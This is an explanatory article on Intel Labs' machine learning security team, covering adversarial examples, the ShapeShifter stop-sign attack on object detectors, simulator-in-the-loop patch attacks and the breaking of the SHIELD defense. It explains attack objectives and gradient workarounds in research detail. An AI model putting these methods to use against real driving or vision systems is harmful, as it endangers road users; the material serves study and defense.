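# Machine learning security research at Intel Labs' Security and Privacy Research group

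## The group, its people and the basic ideas of machine learning security

Machine learning security is the study of how to attack and defend programs that learn their behavior from data. Engineers can find many flaws in conventional software by reading its code. An image classifier's behavior instead depends on millions of numerical weights that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which inputs will make it fail. An attacker can search for those inputs, copy the model, or tamper with the data it learns from.

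From about 2017, a team within the wider Security and Privacy Research group at Intel Labs, the research arm of the chipmaker Intel, worked on all of these problems. It is best known for ShapeShifter, a printed stop sign that an object detector (a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names it) mistakes for something else. Intel Labs' *The Future of Security and Privacy*, an undated overview, lists the security of AI models alongside post-quantum cryptography, computing on encrypted data and deepfake detection. It also lists confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted while the processor uses it, and federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together without sharing their data. OpenFL, Intel's software for federated learning, combines those last two areas with the machine learning work.

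### People and names

Jason Martin, a principal engineer, led the team for years. Cory Cornelius, a research scientist, worked with him from the ShapeShifter period on. Cornelius received a doctorate in computer science from Dartmouth College in 2013, and his Intel staff profile gives his main interest as how systems that rely on probabilistic models fail under deliberate attack. Li Chen worked on malware detection and on early defenses for image classifiers. Weilin Xu, Marius Arvinte and Sebastian Szyller were on the team in January 2025, when they, Cornelius and Nageen Himayat announced LLMart, a toolkit for attacking language models.

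Intel has used at least three names for the team. The undated overview lists Martin as a principal engineer in the "Security Solutions Lab", next to a remark of his from April 2020. In December 2022 Intel introduced him as the leader of the "Secure Intelligence Team". *LLMart*, by Cornelius, Arvinte and colleagues, gave their affiliation in January 2025 as the "Trusted & Distributed Intelligence team". These may be successive names for one unit or the names of nested units. In either case, the research is connected by its people and its subject.

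### The Georgia Tech center and the DARPA contract

Much of the early work came out of a partnership with the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Intel funded the Intel Science & Technology Center for Adversary-Resilient Security Analytics (ISTC-ARSA). The center set out to study the weaknesses of machine learning algorithms and to improve the resilience of applications built on them, such as security analytics, search engines, face and voice recognition and fraud detection. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Intel Labs met every year. At their second retreat, in May 2018, they spent two days on Intel's campus in Portland, Oregon, going over a multi-year plan.

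Students of Georgia Tech professor Polo Chau, including Nilaksh Das and Shang-Tse Chen, did most of the partnership's computer vision work. In February 2018 the center announced SHIELD, a defense that uses JPEG compression to protect image classifiers, and in April it released code for the physical attack on object detectors that became ShapeShifter. The same people worked on both defenses and attacks, and the Intel team continued to do so.

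Das, Chen and their colleagues also built MLsploit, a framework for interactive experiments with attacks on machine learning, and presented it at the KDD data mining conference in 2019. As part of the center's malware work, Carter Yagemann and Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech and Salmin Sultana and Li Chen of Intel Labs built Barnum, which detects malicious documents. It detects them from anomalies in a hardware trace of the path a program takes through its code.

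In April 2020 Intel announced that it and Georgia Tech would lead a team in Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Intel was the prime contractor for the four-year, multimillion-dollar effort, and Martin was its principal investigator. The first phase concerned object detection. The idea was to use the coherence of real scenes, whose objects fit together in space, over time and in meaning, because a deception may lack that coherence.

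### Where the team went

Martin has since left Intel for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security* lists him as Director, Adversarial Research. Patent Leaderboard's *Jason Martin* names him, together with Kenneth Yeung, as an inventor on HiddenLayer's patent *Generative AI model protection using sidecars* (2025), which was filed on August 1, 2024. He was still leading the Intel team in the December 2022 announcement, so he most likely changed employers between those dates.

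The patent also reflects his shift to language models. Companies often train a general language model further for their own purposes, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The proposed remedy is to run each prompt through a second model that still refuses such requests, and to block or change the prompt if the second model refuses it. Cornelius and the others who stayed at Intel moved to language models at about the same time, with LLMart.

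Szyller left next, to become an assistant professor of computer science at Aalto University in Finland from September 1, 2025, according to the university's page *Sebastian Szyller*. In the abstract of Aalto University's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a seminar he gave while still at Intel Labs, he argued that early machine learning systems had mostly theoretical vulnerabilities, whereas modern ones face sophisticated attacks. His examples were adversarial examples against computer vision, prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads) and model extraction (copying a model). He now runs the Trustworthy & Adversarial Computing Lab, which he wants to turn into a hub for such research across universities and industry, according to HAIC's *New security professor at Aalto*. The lab keeps its own copy of LLMart, one of the Intel team's tools, on the code-sharing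 site GitHub.

On July 13, 2026, Intel archived the *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit* (MART), which the Intel Labs team had built with DARPA funding for composing attacks. The code is still readable, but Intel no longer maintains it, fixes bugs or accepts patches, and advises anyone who still needs it to maintain their own copy.

All this happened while Intel was shrinking. According to CRN's *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results*, its workforce fell by about 22 percent, from 108,900 in December 2024 to about 85,100 a year later. Shilov (2026), in *Intel continues layoffs with cuts to its IT department*, put the total reduction under Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive since March 2025, at 27,800 by November 2026. The cuts also reached research. In September 2026, Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* (2026) reported that Intel was closing a laboratory that worked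 on AI agents and faster language models, and laying off its 13 employees, who were a different team from the machine learning security researchers. The company-wide totals don't show how the cuts affected the security researchers, and the archiving of one repository is weak evidence either way. Intel Labs was still releasing work of this kind in July 2025, when it published code for testing whether doctored images can hijack AI agents that operate a computer.

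### Adversarial examples

Most of the team's research concerns adversarial examples: inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers at the University of Oxford describe them as inputs that may resemble genuine ones but cause a network to misclassify them. The usual formal definition has two conditions. Write C for a classifier, x for an ordinary input such as a photograph, and C(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. An altered input x' is an adversarial example if

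C(x') ≠ C(x) and d(x, x') ≤ ε.

The first condition requires the label to change. In the second, d is some measure of the distance between the two inputs and ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget, the largest distance allowed.

For images, d is very often the largest change to any single number in the picture. A digital color image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. If ε is 16 out of 255, a red value of 120 can change to anything from 104 to 136, which a person would hardly notice.

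Such a small change can have a large effect because the attacker can change every number in the image at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Take a toy classifier that rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker moves each number up or down by ε, choosing the direction that helps the attack, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. If the weights average 0.001 in size, changing one number shifts the score by about 0.00006, and changing all of them shifts it by about 9.4. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. The standard attack therefore works in small steps. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each number to increase the error, takes a step in that direction, trims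 any change larger than ε, and repeats.

The definition is incomplete because it leaves out the correct answer. It assumes that the classifier was right about x and that anything within ε of x still shows the same thing. This uses distance as a substitute for human judgment, which works badly in some cases. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many of its pixel values a great deal, though any person would call it the same picture.

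The gap is even wider for a physical adversarial attack, in which the attacker changes an object in the world, such as a sign or a shirt, rather than editing the camera's digital image. An attacker who prints a fake stop sign doesn't have to keep each color within 16 steps of the original, but the print must stay on the sign. With an adversarial patch, a printed or rendered pattern that makes a model err, the attacker can likewise change anything inside one area of the scene but nothing outside it. These attacks are limited by area, or by which surfaces the attacker can reach, instead of by ε.

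Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so that C(x') ≠ C(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer t and succeeds only if C(x') = t. If there are a thousand possible labels and the original image is correctly labeled, 999 of them count as success for an untargeted attack but only one does for a targeted attack. Success rates for the two are therefore not comparable, even on the same model with the same ε. Making a detector miss a stop sign can cause an accident, but an attacker who can make it report a chosen object has much finer control over what the car does next.

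### What the attacker knows

The step-by-step attack needs a gradient, and how the attacker gets it depends on what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and how any defense works, and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge. They can send inputs to the system and learn from the answers, or they can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also fools the real one. It often does, because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Typically, they know the object detector, perhaps because anyone can download it, but don't know what defense its owner has added.

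The argument for white-box testing is that secrets leak, and a defense that depends on secrecy offers little protection once an attacker learns about it. An attacker who knows the defense can design an attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. White-box testing can still seem unfairly pessimistic, since few real attackers will have a company's weights.

A threat model sets out these choices: what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. Without one, a robustness figure can't be interpreted. If a report says only that a classifier is "70 percent accurate under attack", the defense could be excellent or useless, depending on ε. At ε = 0 the attacker can't change anything, so the figure is the classifier's ordinary accuracy. At ε = 128/255 the attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray rectangle, so the classifier has to give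 them all the same label. On a test with ten equally common classes, it will then be right 10 percent of the time, however good the defense. Between those two values, accuracy against the best possible attack can only fall as ε grows.

A machine learning model that holds up under one threat model will also hold up under any other in which the attacker has only some of the same capabilities, but it may fail against an attacker with additional ones. People nevertheless kept assuming that robustness to a weaker attacker implied robustness to a stronger one, and the GARD program was in part a response to that mistake. In announcing its contract, Intel wrote that existing defenses protected against specific, predefined attacks but remained vulnerable to others. After the program had begun, DARPA (2021) likewise wrote that developers often believed a defense would work across a range of attacks,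 then found that it failed against even minor variations.

Even with a complete threat model, an experiment tries only the inputs that a particular attack finds, while the definition covers every x' within the budget. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may be weak. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can lower the measured figure.

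## Physical attacks on object detectors and their testing in simulation

An object detector is harder to fool than an image classifier because it gives many answers for a picture instead of one. Faster R-CNN, the detector that the Intel and Georgia Tech researchers attacked, works in two stages. One network marks rectangles of the image, called region proposals, that may contain an object. Another network then names what is in each rectangle and adjusts its edges. A single stop sign usually falls inside several overlapping proposals of different sizes and shapes. The detector can report the sign if it still labels any one of them "stop sign", so the attacker has to change the answer for all of them at once.

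A printed attack is harder still, because the printer shifts the colors, the camera adds blur and noise, and the distance, angle and light change as the car moves. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) reported that another team's altered stop sign, which had fooled a classifier given a tight crop of the sign, did not fool two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. To fool them, a pattern would have to work across a wide range of scales, angles, lighting and box positions, and according to the paper there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist".

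### How ShapeShifter works

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, produced such a pattern six months later. They began with a picture of an ordinary stop sign, s₀, and searched for an altered sign, s, that Faster R-CNN would take for a target class y' of their choosing. The search minimizes

average over b and t of [ (1/m) Σᵢ Lᵢ(M_t(b, s), y') ] + c · ‖s − s₀‖²

Here b is a background photograph and t is a random transformation that moves, rotates or resizes the sign. M_t(b, s) is the picture made by transforming the sign and laying it over the background. The detector generates m region proposals in that picture, and Lᵢ measures how far its prediction for proposal i is from the target, for example "person". The last term penalizes differences from the ordinary sign, with weight c. A smaller c makes the sign gaudier, but the attack is more likely to still work once the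 sign is printed.

The average over b and t is called Expectation over Transformation, which other researchers had invented for classifiers. A pattern tuned to a single view may depend on exact pixel alignment and stop working when the camera moves an inch. Averaging over many random views favors patterns that work in most of them. In practice, the program draws a handful of random views at each step and averages over those. The resulting sign should tolerate the kinds of distortion the attacker simulated, but the attacker has no reason to expect it to tolerate others.

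Averaging over the m proposals handles the detector's many outputs, but it runs into a technical problem. To save computation, Faster R-CNN discards most proposals before classifying any objects, mainly those that overlap a higher-scoring one. Keeping or discarding a proposal is a yes-or-no decision, so it has no gradient for the attack to follow. Chen and colleagues worked around this by running the proposal network at each step and treating the coordinates of the surviving proposals as constants. They then computed the gradient through the classification stage alone, updated the sign and repeated the process with new proposals. This method ignores how changing the sign's colors affects which proposals are kept within a step, but they found it good enough.

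Squared distance is a poor measure of what people notice, and with a small c the search produced signs that people could hardly recognize. The researchers therefore manually restricted the changes to the red area, leaving the white lettering intact.

### Tests indoors and from a moving car

The researchers printed signs designed to be detected as a "person" or a "sports ball", and one untargeted sign. Both target objects are roughly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. They photographed each sign from 15 indoor positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Faster R-CNN detected the "person" sign as a person in 13 of the 15 photographs (87 percent). It detected the "sports ball" sign as a ball in only 6 (40 percent), and as a cake in 8 more. It detected each of these two signs as a stop sign only once. Subtler versions, made with a larger c, worked much less often, with the "person" version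 succeeding in 2 photographs.

These figures depend on the confidence threshold for counting a detection, which Chen and colleagues set at 30 percent instead of the software's default of 50. They described this as the stricter choice. That is true for hiding a sign, because even a low-confidence "stop sign" detection counts against the attack, but the lower threshold is more lenient for the targeted results. At the default threshold, the "person" sign would have succeeded in 9 photographs instead of 13. The other four were all taken from 20 to 30 feet away.

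For the drive-by tests, the researchers set each printed stop sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove toward the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a phone filming through the windshield. The video of the "person" sign has 405 frames, or about 17 seconds. The detector found the real sign in every frame. For the printed sign, it reported a person in 190 frames (47 percent), a stop sign in 1, and nothing in 214 (53 percent). The attack therefore kept the detector from detecting the printed stop sign in all but one frame, but produced the intended label in fewer than half.

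The other two drives also succeeded. In one, the detector reported a ball in 161 of 445 frames and never a stop sign. In the other, which used the untargeted sign, it reported nothing in 361 of 367 frames and a bird in the other 6. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so these results count as three successful drives rather than 1,217 separate trials. Still, they were enough to refute the claim that no such pattern existed. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) soon described a rival method that used posters and stickers to hide stop signs from a detector, and stickers to make it report stop signs that weren't there.

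ShapeShifter was limited in that it was a white-box attack and its changes were easy to see. Chen and colleagues expected that a person would probably notice the changes but still recognize a stop sign. All three signs failed at an angle of 60 degrees, which the researchers tested only from 5 feet away. The failure is consistent with how Expectation over Transformation works, because they had not simulated that kind of distortion.

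The signs also transferred poorly to other models, so an attacker who didn't know which detector a car used could not count on them working. Chen and colleagues wrote that they tried eight other detectors, but their table lists only seven. Six of those seven found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted sign. The "person" sign transferred better. Three of the seven detectors found a stop sign in 4 photographs or fewer, and the other four found one in 11 or more.

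### Moving the tests into a simulator

Each physical attack took several rounds of design, printing and testing, so the team looked for a cheaper method. In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) turned to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic streets, weather, traffic and sensors. They had already printed a ShapeShifter pattern on a T-shirt, and a detector had classified its wearer as a bird with 98 percent confidence. On a simulated pedestrian, the same pattern worked from only a limited set of camera positions. They then used CARLA to design a new pattern that covered the whole shirt, which worked from more positions and from farther away.

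Cornelius and colleagues also used the simulator to illustrate a possible defense. CARLA can produce a depth image, in which each pixel records distance instead of color. An ordinary detector recognized a stop sign by its shape from the depth image alone. Printed colors don't alter depth, so to fool a car that checks both color and depth, an attacker would also have to change the sign's geometry. They gave only one example, reported no success rate, and did not try to defeat the defense.

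By October 2021 the team had a version of ShapeShifter for vehicles in CARLA, which it published in *Object Sensing and Cognition for Adversarial Robustness*, Intel Labs' repository for its submissions to the GARD program. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) then presented a general tool built by Intel and the nonprofit research organization MITRE. Users specify a scene's weather, traffic, pedestrians and cameras in a configuration file, and the tool produces images with correct labels for every object. Anyone with the same file can recreate the scene or change just one thing in it. In one demonstration, a detector misclassified a simulated Tesla with an adversarial paint job as an orange.

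The tool made the lighting on test patches more realistic. Most researchers pasted the patch into a finished picture, so a patch on a shady sidewalk stayed brightly lit. A better method estimates how the scene changes colors and corrects the patch before pasting it, but the result still looks slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues instead put a green rectangle into the simulated scene and replaced its surface with the adversarial pattern before CARLA drew the image, so the patch got the same shadows, reflections and lighting as everything else.

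The researchers used the tool to test a defense that removes the background of a video, and any patch on it, before the model looks for people. With a fixed camera, the defense erased a patch on a wall. When the camera moved slightly, the patch remained, because the defense relies on a still background. A patch designed to disrupt pedestrian tracking also depended on the videos used to make it. It worked poorly when optimized on one video, better with five and best with ten. These examples cover only a few scenes and don't include success rates, but simulation let the researchers repeat a scene and change only the camera's motion, which would be very hard on a real street.

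### Putting the simulator inside the attack

Rendering a patch properly makes the test fairer, but it also makes the attack harder to compute because CARLA's graphics engine provides no gradient. Researchers therefore kept designing patches by pasting them onto images. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that these patches usually look very different once they are in the simulated scene, and the attack weakens.

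The Intel team's answer grew out of MART, its now archived attack toolkit. Intel Labs designed MART to let researchers assemble an attack from interchangeable parts, including standard optimizers from the PyTorch machine learning library. One part creates the pattern, another combines it with the image, and others keep it within a set limit and check that it obeys the threat model. To compare an unlimited patch with a barely visible one, a researcher can replace only the part that sets the limit. Version 0.6.0 added both kinds of patch attack on detectors, along with a "simulation-in-loop adversary", according to Intel Labs' *Releases*.

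Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used MART to run such attacks in CARLA. Let S(δ) be the simulator's image of a scene in which the attacker has changed a poster by δ. Let R(δ) be a crude image in which a simple program, which does have a gradient, has tilted the flat poster into the right position. The attack feeds the detector

R(δ) + stop[ S(δ) − R(δ) ]

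where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The two R terms cancel, so the detector receives exactly the simulator's image. The gradient, however, comes from R alone. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 in the crude image and 90 in the simulator's, because the poster is in shade. The attack measures its success with the true value, 90, and assumes that brightening the poster by 1 brightens the image by 1. The real effect may be only 0.75, but the direction is right, and the next step begins with a fresh image from the simulator.

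Xu and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated street scenes, using a Faster R-CNN model that detects vehicles and pedestrians. They measured AP50, which combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least 50 percent of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Change allowed to the poster | Simulator in the loop | AP50 |
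|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.29% |
| Unlimited | No | 38.73% |
| 2/255 per color value | Yes | 33.20% |
| 4/255 | Yes | 17.12% |
| 8/255 | Yes | 4.22% |
| Unlimited | Yes | 0.00% |

An attacker who had feedback from the simulator but could change each color in the poster by only 2 steps out of 255 did more damage than one who could change the poster freely but had no feedback. With a limit of 8 steps, the attack increased false objects from 15 to 110 and missed objects from 306 to 436. The detector was a weak target because it already missed many objects before the attack.

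The same method works with a real printer and camera in place of the simulator. Xu and colleagues printed six photographs, took pictures of the printout with a phone, used the classifier's mistakes to adjust the pattern, and printed again. With a limit of 4/255, the classifier got none of the six right after 12 rounds. It got three right when they designed the pattern without this feedback, and five with no attack. Six images is a very small sample. The attacker also needs pictures from a camera like the target's at every step, which are much harder to get at an intersection than at a desk. Xu and colleagues left robustness to changing surroundings to future work.

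*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, July 2026) addressed that problem. The group at Georgia Tech includes Polo Chau, a co-author of ShapeShifter. ALLUDE links a newer version of the graphics engine behind CARLA to a differentiable renderer, so an attacker can optimize the surface of any three-dimensional object, not just a flat poster. The researchers sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, attack method and detector. In 14 of them, the detector couldn't find the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86, where success meant lowering the detector's score for the object below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

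The type of object mattered most. Attacks succeeded on traffic lights in 8 of 8 cases, on stop signs in 3 of 10, on pedestrians in 1 of 10 and on fire hydrants in none of 10. The stop sign result comes from new attacks, not a repeat of ShapeShifter, and ten cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but it does suggest that stop signs, the team's most famous target, are not especially easy to attack. The camera's path mattered second most. Attacks succeeded in 78 percent of cases with a fixed, raised camera but in only 20 percent when the camera flew past the object. In these tests, the attacker had optimized each pattern for the exact weather and camera path used, an advantage that a real attacker would rarely have.

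In a separate test, Phute and colleagues gave a simulated car one fixed pattern and varied the conditions. Their pattern brought the score to 0 in all nine kinds of weather, but a random pattern also brought it to 0 at night and to 0.03 in heavy rain. When the camera circled the car at a distance, the score under their pattern was 0.95. Three patterns from earlier research were also less effective when the camera moved. A camera on a car approaching a sign also moves, though on a simpler path than a circle, so an attack's success from fixed viewpoints probably overstates the danger on the road.

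### From a fooled detector to a dangerous car

Chen and colleagues conceded that many real systems probably don't use an off-the-shelf detector like theirs, and asked why a safety system would need to recognize sports balls at all. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised the more basic objection that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with missing ones anyway. Cornelius and colleagues granted in 2019 that knocking over a sign is easier, but warned against underestimating what attackers will do. Their reply is rather weak for stop signs, but stronger for attacks that have no simpler equivalent, such as a poster that makes a car see obstacles on an empty road.

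Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving, without inside knowledge of the system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published methods for hiding signs, not including ShapeShifter, on four recent car models from best-selling brands. Of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, 28 failed completely. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car.

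Wang and colleagues traced part of the failure to memory. Three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers hid it for a full minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each of ten such moments, the chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. ShapeShifter's "person" sign was still detected as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, which might have been enough for a car with this kind of memory to remember it. But the shortest exposure the researchers tested was a full second, not a single frame.

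Other parts of a self-driving system can also cancel an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used patches on the road to attack three complete driving programs in CARLA. Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three, but those designed to steer it out of its lane failed at first, even though they changed the direction output by the machine learning model. Two of the programs compare that direction with the next GPS point on the route and follow the GPS if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, the attack succeeded on one program. The other still held its course, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands.

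Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on one of the programs impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town. But they tested only two locations and had to switch off realistic lighting on the patches. The rule did nothing against the stopping attacks, which are also dangerous because they can make a car halt in traffic for no reason.

Two attacks did affect the driving itself. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a physical test vehicle to go straight and showed it a series of patches on a phone screen. The vehicle steered left, straight or right as the patches changed, and completed the whole sequence in both test environments. *Off the Rails* (2026) covers planners that turn camera images directly into a path. On one recorded drive, a patch doubled the collision rate of two such planners, from 16.7 to 33.3 percent,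 though it never sent them off the road or into the wrong lane. Both results weaken the assumption that the rest of the system will catch the detector's mistakes, especially in designs where one network does most of the driving, although neither result concerns a car on the market.

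## Defenses and what happens when the attacker knows them

If engineers can't count on the rest of a car to catch a fooled model's mistakes, they have to make the model harder to fool. The Intel and Georgia Tech researchers first tried cleaning up each picture before it reached an image classifier, but this failed almost completely once the attacker knew about it. They later turned to training classifiers on adversarial examples, which has held up better but makes the models less accurate on ordinary pictures.

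### How SHIELD works

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) bases its defense on JPEG, the common format for compressing photographs. JPEG cuts a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each square as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the fine patterns, which people hardly notice. An attack that changes every pixel slightly tends to add this kind of fine detail, so compression removes much of it. Rounding also hinders the attacker directly, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded result unchanged, so there is no useful gradient to follow.

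SHIELD picks the compression quality for each square at random from four settings (20, 40, 60 or 80, where 100 is the best), so an attacker can't predict exactly what the compression will do. Because heavy compression also confuses an ordinary classifier, the researchers retrained four copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, each on images compressed at one of the four settings. Each copy classifies the incoming picture, and SHIELD uses the label with the most votes.

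The method takes little computation, which mattered to Intel. A desktop computer compressed 50,000 test images this way in 150 seconds, and the video hardware in Intel's processors ran ordinary JPEG compression up to 24 times faster than the software versions. A simpler version, without the randomness or the retraining, came 16th among more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition for defenses.

Das and colleagues claimed that their approaches eliminated up to 94 percent of black-box attacks and 98 percent of gray-box attacks. Their results show that these figures measure the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the undefended network classified 75.6 percent of images correctly. An attack called DeepFool cut that to 9.8 percent, a loss of 65.8 points. SHIELD raised accuracy to 71.9 percent, recovering 94 percent of the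 loss. The 98 percent figure comes from putting plain JPEG compression in front of the original network, which raised accuracy to 74.4 percent without any randomness, retraining or voting.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so its images sit just across the boundary between two labels, and almost any disturbance can push them back. Even JPEG compression at its highest quality setting was enough. SHIELD's extra parts helped more against an attack that changed color values by up to 4 steps out of 255, where SHIELD scored 65.6 percent and the best single JPEG setting scored 62.5 percent.

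In all these tests, the attacker prepared the images against the ordinary network, without compression, retraining or voting. Even the "black-box" attacker usually knew the network's design, so most of these attacks were gray-box in the sense used here. But none of the attackers knew about the defense. Das and colleagues mentioned two published techniques for getting a gradient through JPEG compression but tested neither. They wrote that it was unclear whether one of them would work against SHIELD's added randomness.

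### The team attacks its own defense

A year later, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) ran the missing test in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. All six researchers except Cornelius had worked on SHIELD. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, set ε at 16 out of 255, and ran the standard step-by-step attack for 20 steps. The attack always targeted the label that the attacked model ranked as least likely for the original picture, which should be the hardest label to reach.

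Each part of SHIELD that blocks the gradient turned out to have a workaround. The researchers replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation that does have a gradient. A majority vote has no gradient either, so they averaged the networks' scores instead. To deal with the random quality settings, they averaged over all four. The attacker then works with the combined score

(1/16) Σ_M Σ_q f(J(x, q), M)

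where M runs over the four networks and q over the four settings, J(x, q) is the smooth version of compressing picture x at setting q, and f gives a network's scores for the 1,000 labels. ShapeShifter relied on the same idea when it averaged over random views of a stop sign. A random step protects a model only if the attacker can't find one change that works for most of the possible outcomes.

The researchers ran the attack under four threat models. The table gives the accuracy of the original SHIELD, with its four retrained copies.

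| What the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The networks' design only | 38.1% |
| The design and the defense, but no weights | 21.4–30.3% |
| The design, the defense and one network's weights | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

With full knowledge of the defense, the attacker got the chosen label for 643 of the 1,000 pictures. SHIELD classified only 17 correctly.

Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too similar. All four started from the same weights, so a change that fooled one would tend to fool the others. The average similarity between pairs of networks was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means their weights point in the same direction. When the researchers trained four networks from scratch instead, the average fell to 0.42, and the success rate of targeted attacks with full knowledge of the defense fell to 48.9 percent. They concluded that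 using less similar networks makes SHIELD more robust to targeted attacks.

That is correct, but not very reassuring. Training from scratch reduced the number of pictures that received the attacker's label by 154, from 643 to 489, but the number classified correctly rose by only 5, from 17 to 22. The other 149 received a different wrong label. This would help a face recognition system if the attacker had to pass as one particular person, which is close to an example that Cornelius and colleagues gave. It would do little for a car, where almost any label other than "stop sign" is dangerous.

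Keeping SHIELD's weights secret, for example in protected hardware, made it much harder for an attacker to choose which wrong answer it gave, but did not protect its accuracy. In this test, the attacker knew the design and the defense, trained up to four substitute networks on compressed images, and attacked those. Targeted success was 0 percent, but accuracy still fell from 63.3 percent to 30.3 percent with one substitute and 21.4 percent with four. An attacker with four substitutes did almost as much damage as one who had stolen the weights of one of the real networks. The substitutes had learned from the same public photographs as SHIELD, so a company that trains on private data might do better.

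Cornelius and colleagues doubted that a model's owner could keep the defense secret, because so few defenses are known that an attacker can try them all.

They also found an error in the original evaluation. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images fooled his own version of SHIELD but not the public code, although both used the same compression and networks. The public code was cropping each picture to its center before classifying it. Researchers often crop during training but usually turn it off for testing, and the attacks in the 2018 paper had not allowed for the crop. An attacker who doesn't expect it wastes effort changing pixels that never reach the network. When Cornelius removed the crop, his images fooled the public code too.

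According to Cornelius and colleagues, further experiments showed that the crop had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness, though they gave no figure. The published results therefore reflect both compression and cropping, and an attacker who knows about the crop can plan for it. The 2019 tests omitted the crop, which may partly explain why SHIELD's accuracy without any attack was 63.3 percent in 2019, compared with 72.1 percent in 2018. That gap is too large to come from the smaller sample alone.

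### Training on adversarial examples

SHIELD depended on obstacles between the attacker and the gradient. Adversarial training leaves the gradient in place and tries to make it less useful. In the notation of Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, slightly expanded, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' of L(f_θ(x'), y) ]

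Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, x' any altered version within ε of x, and L the error of the network f_θ. The inner maximum is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the network, so the defense does not depend on secrecy. At each training step, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked pictures correctly. The main drawback during training is the added time, since every step now includes an attack of several steps. Earlier research put the training time at 3 to 30 times the usual.

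Most work on adversarial training had focused on the training method. Peng and colleagues, a Georgia Tech and Intel team that included Xu, Cornelius and Martin, asked which network designs benefit most from it. Earlier results conflicted, partly because they came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The team worked mainly on ImageNet and found three design principles for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

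One principle concerns the ratio of the network's width to its depth. Such a network consists of stages, each with a depth D (its number of blocks) and a width W (its number of channels, or parallel feature maps). The team averaged W/D over all stages except the last and found that the most robust networks had an average between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 averages 32, with widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6. The team's version averages 9, with widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13. It is deeper and narrower than ResNet-50 but has about the same number of weights.

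Another principle concerns the first layers, which shrink the picture. Using overlapping windows for this worked better than cutting the picture into separate tiles, as some networks do, especially when the network delayed part of the shrinking.

The last principle covers the blocks themselves. The team added a small component called squeeze and excitation, which strengthens or weakens each channel depending on the picture. It also replaced the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one. An earlier study had found that squeeze and excitation reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced the disagreement to a setting that study had not varied.

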